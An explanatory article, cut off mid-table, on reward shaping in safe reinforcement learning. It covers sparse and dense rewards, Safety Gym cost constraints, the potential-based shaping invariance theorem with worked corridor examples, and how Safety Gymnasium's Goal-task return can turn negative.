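# Reward shaping and its side effects in safe reinforcement learning: dense rewards, negative returns and the trade-off between reward and cost

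## Sparse rewards, shaping terms and safety costs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of it. Designers often care about a rare outcome, such as a robot reaching its destination, but rewarding only that outcome gives the program little to learn from. Reward shaping adds smaller, more frequent rewards to guide the program towards it. As a side effect, these added rewards can change which behaviour earns the most and, where some behaviour is dangerous, how much risk the program takes on the way to the outcome.

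The term "shaping" comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner. According to Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping*, Skinner taught a pigeon to bowl in 1943 by rewarding closer and closer approximations to the right stroke, and he first used the term in print in 1951. An animal trainer keeps raising the standard for a treat, whereas a designer in reinforcement learning usually adds one extra reward and leaves it in place.

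### A robot among hazards

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduces Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for research on safe learning. In one of them, a small robot moves on a flat floor, using one motor to turn and another to drive forwards or backwards. A circle on the floor marks the goal, and other circles mark hazards, which the robot should avoid but can drive through. The simulator randomly changes the layout before every run, so memorising one path does not help.

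The agent is the learning program that controls the robot. The state at a given moment is the robot's speed and the positions of the robot, the goal and the hazards. An action is one pair of motor commands, held for one time step. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means changing the policy.

An episode is one run from start to finish. It ends either by termination or at a time limit. Termination is part of the task and happens when the robot reaches the goal, after which it can earn no more reward. A time limit, say 1,000 steps, is a cut-off that the designer imposes only to stop the run. In Ray and colleagues' version, the goal jumps to a new place whenever the robot reaches it, and the episode continues. To make the arithmetic easier, we assume here that arrival ends the episode unless the text mentions the moving goal.

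The return is the total reward of an episode. It can be a plain sum (the undiscounted return) or a sum in which each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step of delay (the discounted return). With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.37 after 100 steps and about 0.13 after 200. Discounting therefore favours the quicker of two routes to the same reward.

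### Why a reward at the goal alone teaches so little

The designer specifies the goal through the task reward, which here is 1 on arrival and 0 on every other step. This reward is called sparse because it is zero almost everywhere.

An untrained robot will rarely reach a distant goal by chance. Suppose it moves in a random direction on each step. Most of its moves cancel out, so after T steps it is typically about √T step-lengths from where it began, or about 32 after 1,000 steps. If the goal is 100 step-lengths away, the chance of ending the episode at least that far out is about e⁻¹⁰, or one in 22,000. The robot must also have gone in the right direction, and a goal circle six step-lengths across covers only about a hundredth of the ring at that distance. By this rough estimate, the robot would earn a reward about once in a million episodes.

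In simpler environments, the chance of finding the reward at random is known exactly. *The configurable tree graph (CT-graph)* (2023) describes tree-shaped test mazes in which only one end has a reward. In one small configuration, with two branches at each of two levels, a random policy finds the reward once in 83,349 episodes. A policy that had already learned to get through the maze without failing would find it about once in four, since there are four ends, so nearly all of the difficulty is in reaching any end.

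With sparse rewards, failed episodes give the agent no information. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that in goal-directed tasks generally, every unsuccessful episode has the same total reward. An episode in which the robot stops just short of the goal scores zero, and so does one it spends spinning on the spot. Even after a first success, the agent has to work out which of several hundred actions contributed to it.

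The share of steps that carry a reward is not, however, a reliable measure of difficulty. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) shows this on a small map with 101 possible transitions, three of which lead to the goal. Removing up to four unrewarded transitions makes the reward slightly denser by this measure, yet random exploration over 200,000 steps then reached the goal less often, because the removed transitions had been useful routes. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "sparse", a target that is small in space and a reward that comes rarely in time. In its mathematical model of an agent pursuing a target, the small target slows learning. This fits the robot's case, where the problem is missing the circle, but the model is deliberately simple.

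The usual remedy for sparse rewards is a dense reward, which gives the agent a signal on almost every step. For the robot, the natural choice is a reward based on its distance to the goal. The designer adds this auxiliary reward, called the shaping term, to the task reward. It has two common forms. In the first, described in the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent receives minus its distance to the goal on each step. In the second, it receives the reduction in that distance since the previous step, which is positive when it moves closer and negative when it moves away. Safety Gym's dense reward likewise gives a bonus for moving towards the goal.

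Both forms rank a direct drive above aimless spinning, but they produce very different totals. Let the robot start 100 step-lengths out and drive straight in, one length per step. Leaving aside the 1 for arrival, the undiscounted sums are:

| Behaviour | Minus distance, each step | Distance gained, each step |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal in 100 steps | −4,950 | +100 |
| Spinning on the spot for 1,000 steps | −100,000 | 0 |

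A dense reward of either form separates good episodes from bad ones from the first batch. Depending on the task, this changes the final result or only the training time. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent to bring a crystal to a target orientation, once with a dense reward and once with a flat −1 per step plus 100 on success. The paper calls the second scheme sparse because the −1 is the same whatever the agent does. Over five training runs, the agent learned more slowly with the sparse scheme but reached the same performance. In that task, then, the agent found the target by chance often enough to learn without a dense reward, which the million-episode robot would not.

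*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), which covers industrial applications, warns that distance-based rewards may also create artificial local optima, where every small change of behaviour looks worse although a much better policy exists, or may bias the agent towards a suboptimal strategy. If a hazard lies between the robot and the goal, the quickest way to close the distance is straight through the hazard, and the robot earns the bonus at every step of the crossing.

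### How the agent turns rewards into behaviour

A policy-gradient method directly adjusts the policy, which is usually a neural network whose weights determine the probability of each action. The agent runs a batch of episodes, and the method compares each return with a baseline, often the average return. It then changes the weights to make actions from better-than-baseline episodes more probable and actions from worse ones less probable, in proportion to the gap. Subtracting the baseline reduces noise in the update without changing its average direction. The simplest version is REINFORCE, from 1992. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a later and very common method, limits how far the policy moves in a single update. If every episode in the batch returns zero, as happens when an untrained agent faces a sparse reward, there is no gap and the weights do not change.

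The agent can also learn a value estimate, or critic, which predicts the return from a given state if the agent continues with its present policy. The critic learns from one step at a time. For example, if it values the present state at 0.50 and the next at 0.60, the robot earns no reward on the step between them, and γ is 0.99, then a better estimate for the present state is 0 + 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.594. The method moves the estimate part of the way from 0.50 to 0.594. Over many steps, these updates spread the value of the goal back to earlier states, so the agent can judge an action before the episode ends. Many methods use the critic as the baseline for the policy gradient. Under a sparse reward, however, a critic that starts at zero stays at zero until the training data includes a step that reaches the goal.

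### Cost as a separate signal

The reward terms so far give the agent no reason to avoid the hazards. One could subtract a fixed penalty, weighted by λ, for each unsafe step, but Ray and colleagues argue against relying on this. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too low and may learn nothing at all if it is too high, and the designer cannot derive the right value from a safety requirement before training. Even a fixed penalty that works at the end of training does not ensure safety during training.

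Their alternative keeps safety out of the reward. On every step the environment also reports a cost, which in Safety Gym is by default 1 if the robot has done something unsafe and 0 if it has not. The designer chooses a cost limit d, the largest expected total cost that a policy may have. The result is a constrained Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an agent acting step by step, in which the present state contains everything relevant to what comes next.) With r for reward, c for cost, E for the average over episodes and T for the last step, the problem is:

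maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T]  subject to  E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Both sums here are undiscounted. Other papers, such as *SGPC* (2026), which is about safe learning algorithms, discount both reward and cost. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives a more general form with several costs, each with its own limit. A limit on discounted cost differs from a limit on the number of unsafe steps, so readers need to check which one a paper uses before comparing results.

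The limit also applies to the average cost over episodes. With d = 25, a policy satisfies the constraint if it spends 25 steps in hazards in every episode, or if it spends none in half of its episodes and 50 in the other half. The safety probability, which is the share of episodes with zero cost, is 0 in the first case and 50 per cent in the second.

Critics of the constrained approach object that a designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward function. Ray and colleagues accept that someone still has to specify the cost, but they conjecture that a cost function should carry over between tasks better than a reward function does, because a rule such as not striking a person holds whatever the robot is building. More immediately, keeping cost separate from reward lets a designer change the shaping term and still measure safety on the same scale as before.

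### What shaping might change

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a shaping term preserves the optimal policy if it is a difference between "potentials" that the designer assigns to states. Other shaping terms have no such general guarantee.

A shaping term that leaves the optimal policy unchanged may still affect what the agent learns and how fast, because training takes finite time and may stop well short of the optimum. Measuring this effect requires experiments, and their results may not carry over from one task to another. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), for example, trains PPO agents with a limited view to cross grids that contain lava, and varies only the reward signal, including the choice of potential.

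Reward and safety trade off against each other in Safety Gym. Across its 18 environments with unsafe elements, Ray and colleagues found that a version of PPO with an automatically adjusted penalty weight had about a quarter of plain PPO's cost per step and about a quarter of its return. All of these environments use the dense reward, so the comparison shows how a constraint affects an agent trained with a shaped reward, but not how much of the danger came from the shaping.

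The sign of the return matters less often than one might expect. A negative return is not a flaw in itself, but it causes problems when the agent, or the person evaluating it, can choose an alternative that returns zero.

In the moving-goal version of the task, every episode runs to its time limit. Subtracting 1 from the reward on each of 1,000 steps lowers every undiscounted return by 1,000, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If the policy influences when the episode ends, the same subtraction lowers the returns of long episodes more than those of short ones, which can change the ranking. For example, with the minus-distance reward from the table, suppose that driving off the edge of the floor also ended the episode. A robot that could do so on its first step would get a return of about −100, which is better than the −4,950 for driving to the goal.

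In tasks that never end, adding a constant c to every reward changes every discounted value by c/(1 − γ), so the ranking of policies stays the same. For c = −1 and γ = 0.99, the change is −100. Such a shift can still harm learning. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) found in *Reward Centering* that standard methods performed much worse after it, while methods that subtract the average reward were unaffected. Their three-state example suggests why. At γ = 0.99 its values range from about 99 to 101, and the critic has to learn the large part they share accurately before it can detect the difference of 2, which is the only part that can guide a choice.

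The people evaluating an agent can also trade safety for reward. Some evaluations set the return of every unsafe episode to zero before averaging. If safe episodes typically return −50, counting an unsafe episode as zero raises the average.

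## Choosing a shaping term that leaves the best policy unchanged

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a well-known failure of a shaping term. Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. At first the agent earned a reward for getting closer to the goal and lost nothing for getting further from it, so it kept circling the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

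Suppose the bicycle starts 1,000 metres from the goal, and the agent earns 1 for every metre it moves closer and loses nothing for moving away. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000. Riding in a circle of radius 30 metres brings the bicycle about 60 metres closer during one half of each lap and takes it about 60 metres further away during the other half, so each lap earns about 60. After 17 laps the agent has earned about 1,020, more than the direct ride, but is no closer to the goal than when it started.

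The same thing happens with any bonus that counts only improvements. Suppose the designer assigns each state s a potential Φ(s), a number that expresses how promising the state is, and the bonus for moving from s to s' is max(0, Φ(s') − Φ(s)). On a path that returns to its starting state, the rises and falls in Φ cancel, but the bonus counts only the rises, so the agent earns a positive total bonus from every loop on which Φ varies. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* calculates this bonus for an agent that shuttles between two neighbouring cells of a grid. One round trip takes six actions, including the turns, and earns up to 0.118. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, repeating it for ever is worth up to 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2.0, which is of the same order as the return for reaching the goal.

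If the shaping term penalizes lost progress as much as it rewards progress, the agent gains nothing extra by going back and forth. Toryn Klassen's 2016 lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrates this with a row of states in which every move earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move to the right, a step right and a step back earn 2 − 1 = +1, so without discounting the agent can earn more than 100 by repeating them for long enough. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move to the left, the round trip earns −2, as it did before shaping.

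### The invariance theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell turned this repair into a general rule. The designer chooses a potential Φ and adds to the reward for each step from s to s' the term

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor that the agent itself uses. According to their theorem, every policy that is optimal with this term is also optimal without it, and vice versa. The theorem assumes a Markov decision process with a finite number of states. If γ = 1, it also assumes that every policy eventually reaches a final state, which the agent cannot leave and where it earns nothing more. It does not require Φ to be a good guide to the task.

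The proof that this form is sufficient takes a few lines. Add up the discounted shaping terms over the first T steps of any path s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so the two terms cancel. If γ is below 1 and the path continues forever, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent does not choose its starting state, so it cannot influence this remainder. Shaping therefore changes the discounted return of every path from s₀, and the average return of every policy, by the same amount. If V(s) is the value of a policy from state s without shaping, its value with shaping is V(s) − Φ(s).

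This is a little stronger than the theorem, because it preserves the gap between any two policies, including nearly optimal ones. Ng, Harada and Russell's proof starts from the Bellman equation, which expresses the best value of a state through the best values of the states that can follow it. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives the Bellman equation of the shaped task. As *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* points out, the path-by-path version also covers an agent that sees only part of its surroundings, since the terms cancel on every path regardless of what the agent observed.

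### A corridor of five states

A short corridor has five states, numbered 1 to 5. The agent starts in state 1 and can step left or right, but a wall keeps it in state 1 if it steps left from there. Reaching state 5, the goal, ends the episode and gives a task reward of 1. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The potential Φ of a state is minus the number of steps from it to the goal, divided by 4, so states 1 to 5 have potentials of −1, −0.75, −0.5, −0.25 and 0.

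The step from state 1 to state 2 earns 0.9 × (−0.75) − (−1) = 0.325. The three steps after it earn 0.300, 0.275 and 0.250. With discounting, the four come to 0.325 + 0.270 + 0.223 + 0.182 = 1.000, which is −Φ(1), as the proof requires. Other behaviours give the same sum:

| Behaviour | Discounted task reward | Discounted shaping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.729 | 1 | 1.729 |
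| Back once from state 2, then to the goal | 0.590 | 1 | 1.590 |
| Pushing against the wall for ever | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Shaping adds 1 to each total, so their order and the differences between them stay the same. It also gives the agent useful feedback during the episode. In state 2, a step right earns 0.300 and a step left earns −0.150, even before the agent has reached the goal for the first time.

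### The sense in which the form is necessary

Other shaping terms can also leave the best policy unchanged in a particular task. In the corridor, even the positive-only bonus does so at γ = 0.9. From state 4, stepping into the goal gives a return of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, while going back to state 3 before heading to the goal gives 1.2375. Once γ exceeds about 0.905, the detour gives the higher return. At γ = 0.99, moving back and forth between states 3 and 4 forever gives about 12.4, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

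A designer who doesn't know the task needs a potential-based shaping term to guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Suppose a shaping term gives a larger discounted sum on one route between two states than on another route of the same length. Someone can then construct a task in which the second route earns slightly more task reward, but the shaping term makes the first route score higher overall. A term that is safe for every set of transitions and task rewards must avoid all such differences, and only potential-based terms do.

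Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, observes that the earlier proofs of necessity relied on hand-made counterexamples, and uses linear programming to show where they come from. The same analysis shows that a designer who knows the transition probabilities can use any term whose expected value is the same for every action in every state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises every change to a reward that preserves a given task's optimal policies. Designers of learning agents seldom know the transitions in advance, so in practice they use the potential-based form or give up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

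### When the episode ends

The proof assumed an infinite path, but real episodes end. If an episode ends after N steps in state s_N, the shaping adds γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) to the return, and the first term depends on where and when the agent finishes. Grześ gives an example with two adjacent terminal states. Entering the first earns a task reward of 0, and entering the second earns 100. If the first has a potential of 1,000, the second has a potential of 10, and the state before them has a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent prefers the terminal state with no task reward.

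The solution is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. If the episode continued inside the terminal state, the agent would receive a shaping reward of (γ − 1)Φ(s_N) on every further step, and the discounted sum of these rewards would be exactly −γᴺΦ(s_N). Ending the episode removes these rewards, and setting the terminal potential to zero restores their total. Grześ earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but this does not work because the return still includes the potential of the state before the terminal one, which also depends on the agent's actions.

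If every ending has the same nonzero potential, shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only when there is no discounting. In the corridor, subtracting 2 from every potential, including the goal's, would add a final term of −2 × 0.9⁴ = −1.31 to the return of the direct run. That outweighs the discounted task reward of 0.729, so the agent would do better never to reach the goal.

Recent work still omits this condition when arguing for invariance. *PhysEDA* (Yang, 2026) uses shaping to train an agent that places capacitors on a chip, and justifies it by noting that the discounted sum of the shaping terms depends only on the first and last states. But the last state is the finished layout, which the agent chooses, so the shaping term becomes part of the score unless that layout's potential is zero.

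Time limits are harder to handle because the task has not ended when the run stops. Grześ sets the potential to zero at the cut-off as well, as do Müller and Kudenko (2025) in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* keeps the ordinary potential there and bounds the resulting error. With its limit of 324 steps and γ = 0.99, the magnitude of the leftover term is at most about 0.04 times the potential's largest absolute value.

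The right potential for the last state depends on how the learning method handles the cut-off. If the method assumes that no reward can be earned afterwards, the leftover stays in the return, so the potential there should be set to zero. Many methods instead bootstrap, using the critic's estimate of the last state's value in place of the rewards after the cut-off. In a shaped task, an accurate critic estimates V(s_T) − Φ(s_T), so the leftover cancels and the potential should keep its usual value.

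Devlin and Kudenko (2012) stress in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the discount factor in the shaping term must also match the agent's. Dropping γ is an easy mistake because Φ(s') − Φ(s) looks like a plain measure of progress. For example, the corridor could have a steeper potential of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in the first four states and 0 at the goal. From state 4, the final step gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 under either formula. Shuttling between states 4 and 3 forever gives a return of −1.5 with the correct term, so the agent should finish. Without γ in the term, shuttling gives only −0.26, so the agent does better by never entering the goal.

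### What the agent earns on a single step

The theorem concerns discounted sums over whole episodes. A learning agent also responds to individual rewards, and these contain more than progress. Adding and subtracting Φ(s') splits the shaping term in two:

γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = [Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s')

The part in brackets is the agent's progress on that step. The other part depends only on where the agent lands. Since γ − 1 is negative, this part is a small penalty on every step if the potentials are positive and a small bonus if they are negative. In the corridor, an agent that pushes against the wall makes no progress but still receives a bonus of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 each time.

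With discounting, these bonuses add up to 1 over an endless episode, the same total as for any other behaviour. Without discounting, they grow in proportion to the length of the episode. A hundred steps against the wall add up to 10, while the direct run receives 1.15 from shaping and 1 for reaching the goal. Anyone monitoring training by undiscounted returns would see the useless episode score almost five times as high as the direct run, although the agent's discounted objective ranks it lower.

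The terminal potential is zero, so a step from s into any terminal state receives a shaping reward of −Φ(s), which is a bonus when potentials are negative. Suppose falling into a pit beside state 2 of the corridor ends the episode with no task reward. The fall earns +0.75, while the step towards the goal earns +0.30. In the lava grids of *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, with shaping based on straight-line distance, an agent halfway to the goal gets about +0.5 for stepping into the lava and at most about +0.12 for a step forward.

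Over the whole episode, walking to state 2 and falling into the pit earns 0.325 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.000 in discounted shaping reward, the same as reaching the goal. Only the task reward differs, at 0.729 for the goal and 0 for the pit. An agent that has not yet found the goal has not seen this difference, so it may first learn to fall in. In that paper's experiments, early deaths in the lava increased with shaping.

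Lowering the potential near the danger does not solve the problem. If the designer reduces the potential of state 2 from −0.75 to −0.95, the agent receives less reward for walking up to the pit, but the bonus for falling in rises to 0.95. With negative potentials, only the task reward or a separate cost can penalize the fatal step. The theorem compares policies by return alone, so it does not automatically extend to a task with a cost limit.

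### Finding a useful potential

The theorem permits any Φ, so we can choose one that helps learning. Ng, Harada and Russell suggest the optimal value function, which gives the best achievable discounted return from each state. In the corridor, its values for the first four states are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. With these values as potentials, every step towards the goal has a shaped reward of 0 and every other step has a negative shaped reward, so the agent could find the best policy by comparing the shaped rewards of single steps.

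Designers can often estimate these values, although they would not need to train an agent if they already knew them. One of the 1999 experiments used a grid in which each step gave a reward of −1 and a move succeeded with probability 0.8, going in a random direction otherwise. The agent therefore makes roughly 0.8 steps of progress per move, and Φ(s) = −(grid distance to the goal)/0.8 approximates the value of each state. The experiments also tried half this potential. A second grid required the agent to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Its potential rose with each flag collected, by an amount proportional to the estimated number of steps for the whole tour.

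The size of the potential also matters. The step into the goal earns the task reward minus the potential of the state before it. With a goal reward of 1 and value estimates that start at zero, Müller and Kudenko therefore recommend potentials between 0 and 1. A larger potential just before the goal would give the agent a negative reward the first time it reached the goal, even though reaching it is still the best policy in the long run. Their later system, described in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, learns its potential from a model's comparisons of pairs of images. It maps the potential to the range from 0 to 0.9, just below the goal reward, and sets it to zero at terminal states.

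A small step toward the goal can still earn a negative shaping reward. With positive potentials, this happens whenever the step raises Φ by less than Φ(s) × (1 − γ)/γ. For example, a robot starts 200 step-lengths from its goal, with Φ = 1 − distance/200 and γ = 0.99. Each step straight toward the goal raises Φ by 0.005 and earns a shaping reward of 0.00495 − 0.01Φ(s). This becomes negative about halfway, so the robot is penalized for each correct step over the second half of the journey. With a negative potential, Φ = −distance/200, the robot instead earns a small positive reward for retreating while it is more than about 99 step-lengths away.

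No continuous potential avoids both errors for arbitrarily small changes, but a designer can make the threshold independent of position. Müller and Kudenko do this by using a base number raised to the power of Φ as the potential. The shaping term for an improvement of δ in Φ then has the right sign if γ × baseᵟ is greater than 1. With the base of 32 from their experiments and γ = 0.99, δ must be greater than about 0.003, which the robot exceeds on every step.

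### Potentials as initial values

A potential affects learning in the same way as an initial estimate of the values. Wiewiora (2003) proved this for Q-learning in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. In Q-learning, the agent keeps a Q-value for every action in every state, which estimates the discounted return from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each action, the agent moves that action's Q-value part of the way towards the reward plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state.

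Two such agents learn from the same experience. One starts with all its Q-values at zero and receives the shaping reward. The other starts with its Q-values in each state at Φ(s) and receives no shaping. When both go from state 1 to state 2 of the corridor, the first agent's error is 0.325 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.325, and the second's is 0 + 0.9 × (−0.75) − (−1) = 0.325. Both therefore change the Q-value by the same amount, and by induction they do so on every later step. Their Q-values always differ by Φ(s) for every action in state s. Most methods choose actions by the differences between Q-values, so with these methods the two agents also behave identically.

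This helps explain why a poor potential does no permanent harm, since experience gradually overwrites a bad first guess. It also means that in a small task with a table of Q-values, a designer can fill in the table with Φ and leave the reward unchanged. For continuous states, where a neural network replaces the table, the starting values are harder to set, so shaping remains useful.

Initial Q-values can, however, greatly affect how long exploration takes. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in tasks with a goal to reach, the number of steps needed to find the goal for the first time may grow exponentially with the size of the task if the initial values are too low. In deterministic tasks with optimistic initial values, the growth is only polynomial. A designer who picks a potential is in effect choosing initial Q-values too.

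Müller and Kudenko demonstrated the effect on a grid of 25 by 25 cells, using the optimal value function as the potential because it gives the best possible guidance. The agent quickly found the way when its initial Q-values were zero, but it did not converge within 100,000 training steps when they were −1 or +1. If the initial values are too high, each action the agent tries looks worse than the untried ones, so it has to try them all. If they are too low, the first action it tries may look better than the rest, and the agent keeps repeating it.

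### Adding a constant to the potential

A designer can correct such a mismatch without touching the network by adding a constant c to Φ in every non-terminal state. The preferences between those states stay the same. Each ordinary step then earns c(1 − γ) less, and the step into a terminal state earns c less. The discounted sum of every episode that terminates falls by exactly c, so the best policy does not change. With c = 1, the rewards in the corridor become:

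| Step | Shaping reward, Φ from −1 to −0.25 | Shaping reward, Φ from 0 to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Against the wall in state 1 | +0.100 | 0 |
| State 1 to 2 | +0.325 | +0.225 |
| State 2 to 1 | −0.150 | −0.250 |
| State 3 to 4 | +0.275 | +0.175 |
| State 2 into the pit | +0.750 | −0.250 |
| State 4 to the goal | +0.250 | −0.750 |

The shift removes the bonus for standing still and turns the bonus for falling into the pit into a penalty. But it also gives the step into the goal a shaping reward of −0.75, which leaves only 0.25 of the task reward on that step. The table suggests that the shifted version may reduce deaths in training, but *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* tested a shifted potential only on a map without lava.

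Müller and Kudenko calculate which constant to use for Q-learning. The first update raises a Q-value if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the initial Q-value, and lowers it if the shaped reward is smaller. Progress should raise the Q-value and retreat should lower it. If the task gives the same reward r on every ordinary step, the designer can achieve this, apart from the small changes discussed above, by adding b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r to each step's reward. This means subtracting b/(1 − γ) from the potential Φ everywhere except at the endings.

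The grid experiments with a goal reward used initial Q-values of −1, 0 and +1. For each, only the matching constant led to the best policy within 250,000 training steps. This result partly carried over to neural networks. In Mountain Car, a standard task, an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, with a penalty of 1 per step. Only b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably, and b = 1, which cancels the penalty, gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, where the agent earns 1 for every step it keeps a pole upright, every tested value of b at or below zero helped, but positive values ruined learning.

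The drawback is that the agent gets a bonus whenever an episode ends. In the version of the grid with a cost of 1 per step, γ was 0.95, so a matching constant of b = 1 lowers the potentials by 20, and the agent receives about 20 for entering any terminal state. It also receives a bonus when the time limit cuts it off, because Müller and Kudenko set the potential to zero there too. Some runs learned very quickly, but in others the agent kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had run out of time, and those runs never converged within the training budget. Müller and Kudenko advise more caution with the method where episodes are short or where it matters which ending the agent reaches, and safety tasks often have both features.

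### Potentials that change during training

Designers increasingly learn the potential while the agent is training, so Φ does not stay fixed. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the guarantee survives if the shaping term uses each potential as it stood when the agent arrived in the state:

F = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time of arrival in s, and t' is the time of arrival in s'. The terms still cancel because the program subtracts the same number on leaving a state that it added on entering. If it looked up Φ(s) again on departure, the difference between the old and new values would stay in the return, and an agent able to influence that difference could use it to increase its return.

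They tested the result with a potential that carried no information. In a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, each state received a new random potential between 0 and 50 whenever the agent entered it. A second version drew the potential from between 0 and the current distance to the goal, which tended to reward moving away. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes, the agents learned the 41-step route under both versions, though more slowly than without shaping. Shaping with a changing potential is no longer equivalent to choosing initial values, because no initial table can account for later changes in the potential.

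Many modern training methods store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly, but the stored shaping rewards go out of date when the potential changes. The system in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* recalculates all of them after each update of its potential. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) lists replay buffers, bootstrapped critics and reward normalisation among the features that determine whether the guarantees hold in deep reinforcement learning, and considers it unresolved how the speed of changes to the potential relates to the learner's stability.

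## Calculating when the total reward turns negative

A group at Peking University extended OpenAI's Safety Gym to create its successor, Safety Gymnasium (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, *Safety-Gymnasium*, 2023). It keeps the Goal task, in which a robot drives to a circle on the floor and the circle then moves to a new place. Researchers still use this task to compare safe learning methods, for example in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The task's shaping term is simple enough that a designer can calculate an episode's return by hand and see exactly when it falls below zero.

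### The reward in the published code

On every step the robot receives

k(last distance − present distance)

plus a bonus if it has reached the goal. The distance scale k is a plain multiplier. In the formula on Safety Gymnasium's *Goal* page it appears as β, under the name "discount factor", but it has nothing to do with γ: it multiplies the reward of an early step and a late step equally.

The code in Safety Gymnasium's *Task Example* measures the distance from the robot to the centre of the goal, subtracts it from the distance it stored one step earlier, and multiplies the difference by k. It then stores the new distance. If the robot is within the goal's radius, the code adds the bonus, moves the goal and overwrites the stored distance with the distance to the new goal.

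Overwriting the stored distance when a new goal appears prevents a large penalty. Suppose the robot reaches a goal at 0.3 from its centre and the next goal appears 1.5 away. If the program kept the old distance, the next step would include a reward of 0.3 − 1.5 = −1.2, which would more than cancel the bonus of 1 that the robot has just earned. With the reset, the robot keeps what it earned on the first goal and starts from zero on the second.

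The easiest level of the task contains no hazards. The two harder levels use the same reward function and only add objects. Level 1 has eight hazards in a square 3 units wide, and level 2 has ten hazards and ten fragile vases in a square 4 units wide. Hazards therefore affect the cost but don't directly change the reward.

Safety Gym's main source file, *engine.py*, sets k to 1, the bonus to 1, the goal radius to 0.3 and the length of an episode to 1,000 steps. Setting k to 0 makes the reward sparse. A later paper, *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (2022), also sets both k and the bonus to 1 for this task. Safety Gymnasium's code reads k, the bonus and the radius from the goal object, where an experimenter can change them, so it helps to print them before interpreting a total.

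Safety Gym's other two tasks have the same kind of reward. In Button, the robot drives to a highlighted button instead of a circle. In Push, it has to move a box into the goal, and the reward has two distance terms, one for the robot's approach to the box and one for the box's approach to the goal. The first stops counting once the robot is within 0.4 of the box. A robot that moves 1.0 closer to the box and then pushes it 1.2 farther from the goal gets a total reward of −0.2.

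### The return of a whole episode

While the goal stays in one place, the distances between the first and the last cancel, as the potentials did in the invariance proof, and k times the net approach remains. Number the goals in order, and let aᵢ be the robot's distance from goal i when that goal appears and bᵢ its distance when the goal moves or the episode ends. If the robot reaches m goals, then

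undiscounted return = k[(a₁ − b₁) + (a₂ − b₂) + … + (aₘ₊₁ − bₘ₊₁)] + m × bonus

The last bracket belongs to the goal that the robot was still pursuing at the time limit.

Every goal that the robot reaches adds a positive amount, as long as the robot was outside the goal's radius when the goal appeared. Only the last, unreached goal can reduce the total. The return is therefore negative when the robot ends further from the last goal than it was when that goal appeared, and the increase in distance is greater than the reward it had already earned. If the robot never reaches a goal, any net increase in distance is enough. If it has reached one goal from 1.5 away, it has earned 1.2 + 1 = 2.2, so it has to end more than 2.2 further from the next goal to bring the total below zero. Safety Gym's default settings include no walls to stop a robot from driving that far.

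With the default values, four episodes work out like this:

| Episode | Distance reward | Bonus | Undiscounted return | Return with k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drifting from 1.5 to 3.0 away | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
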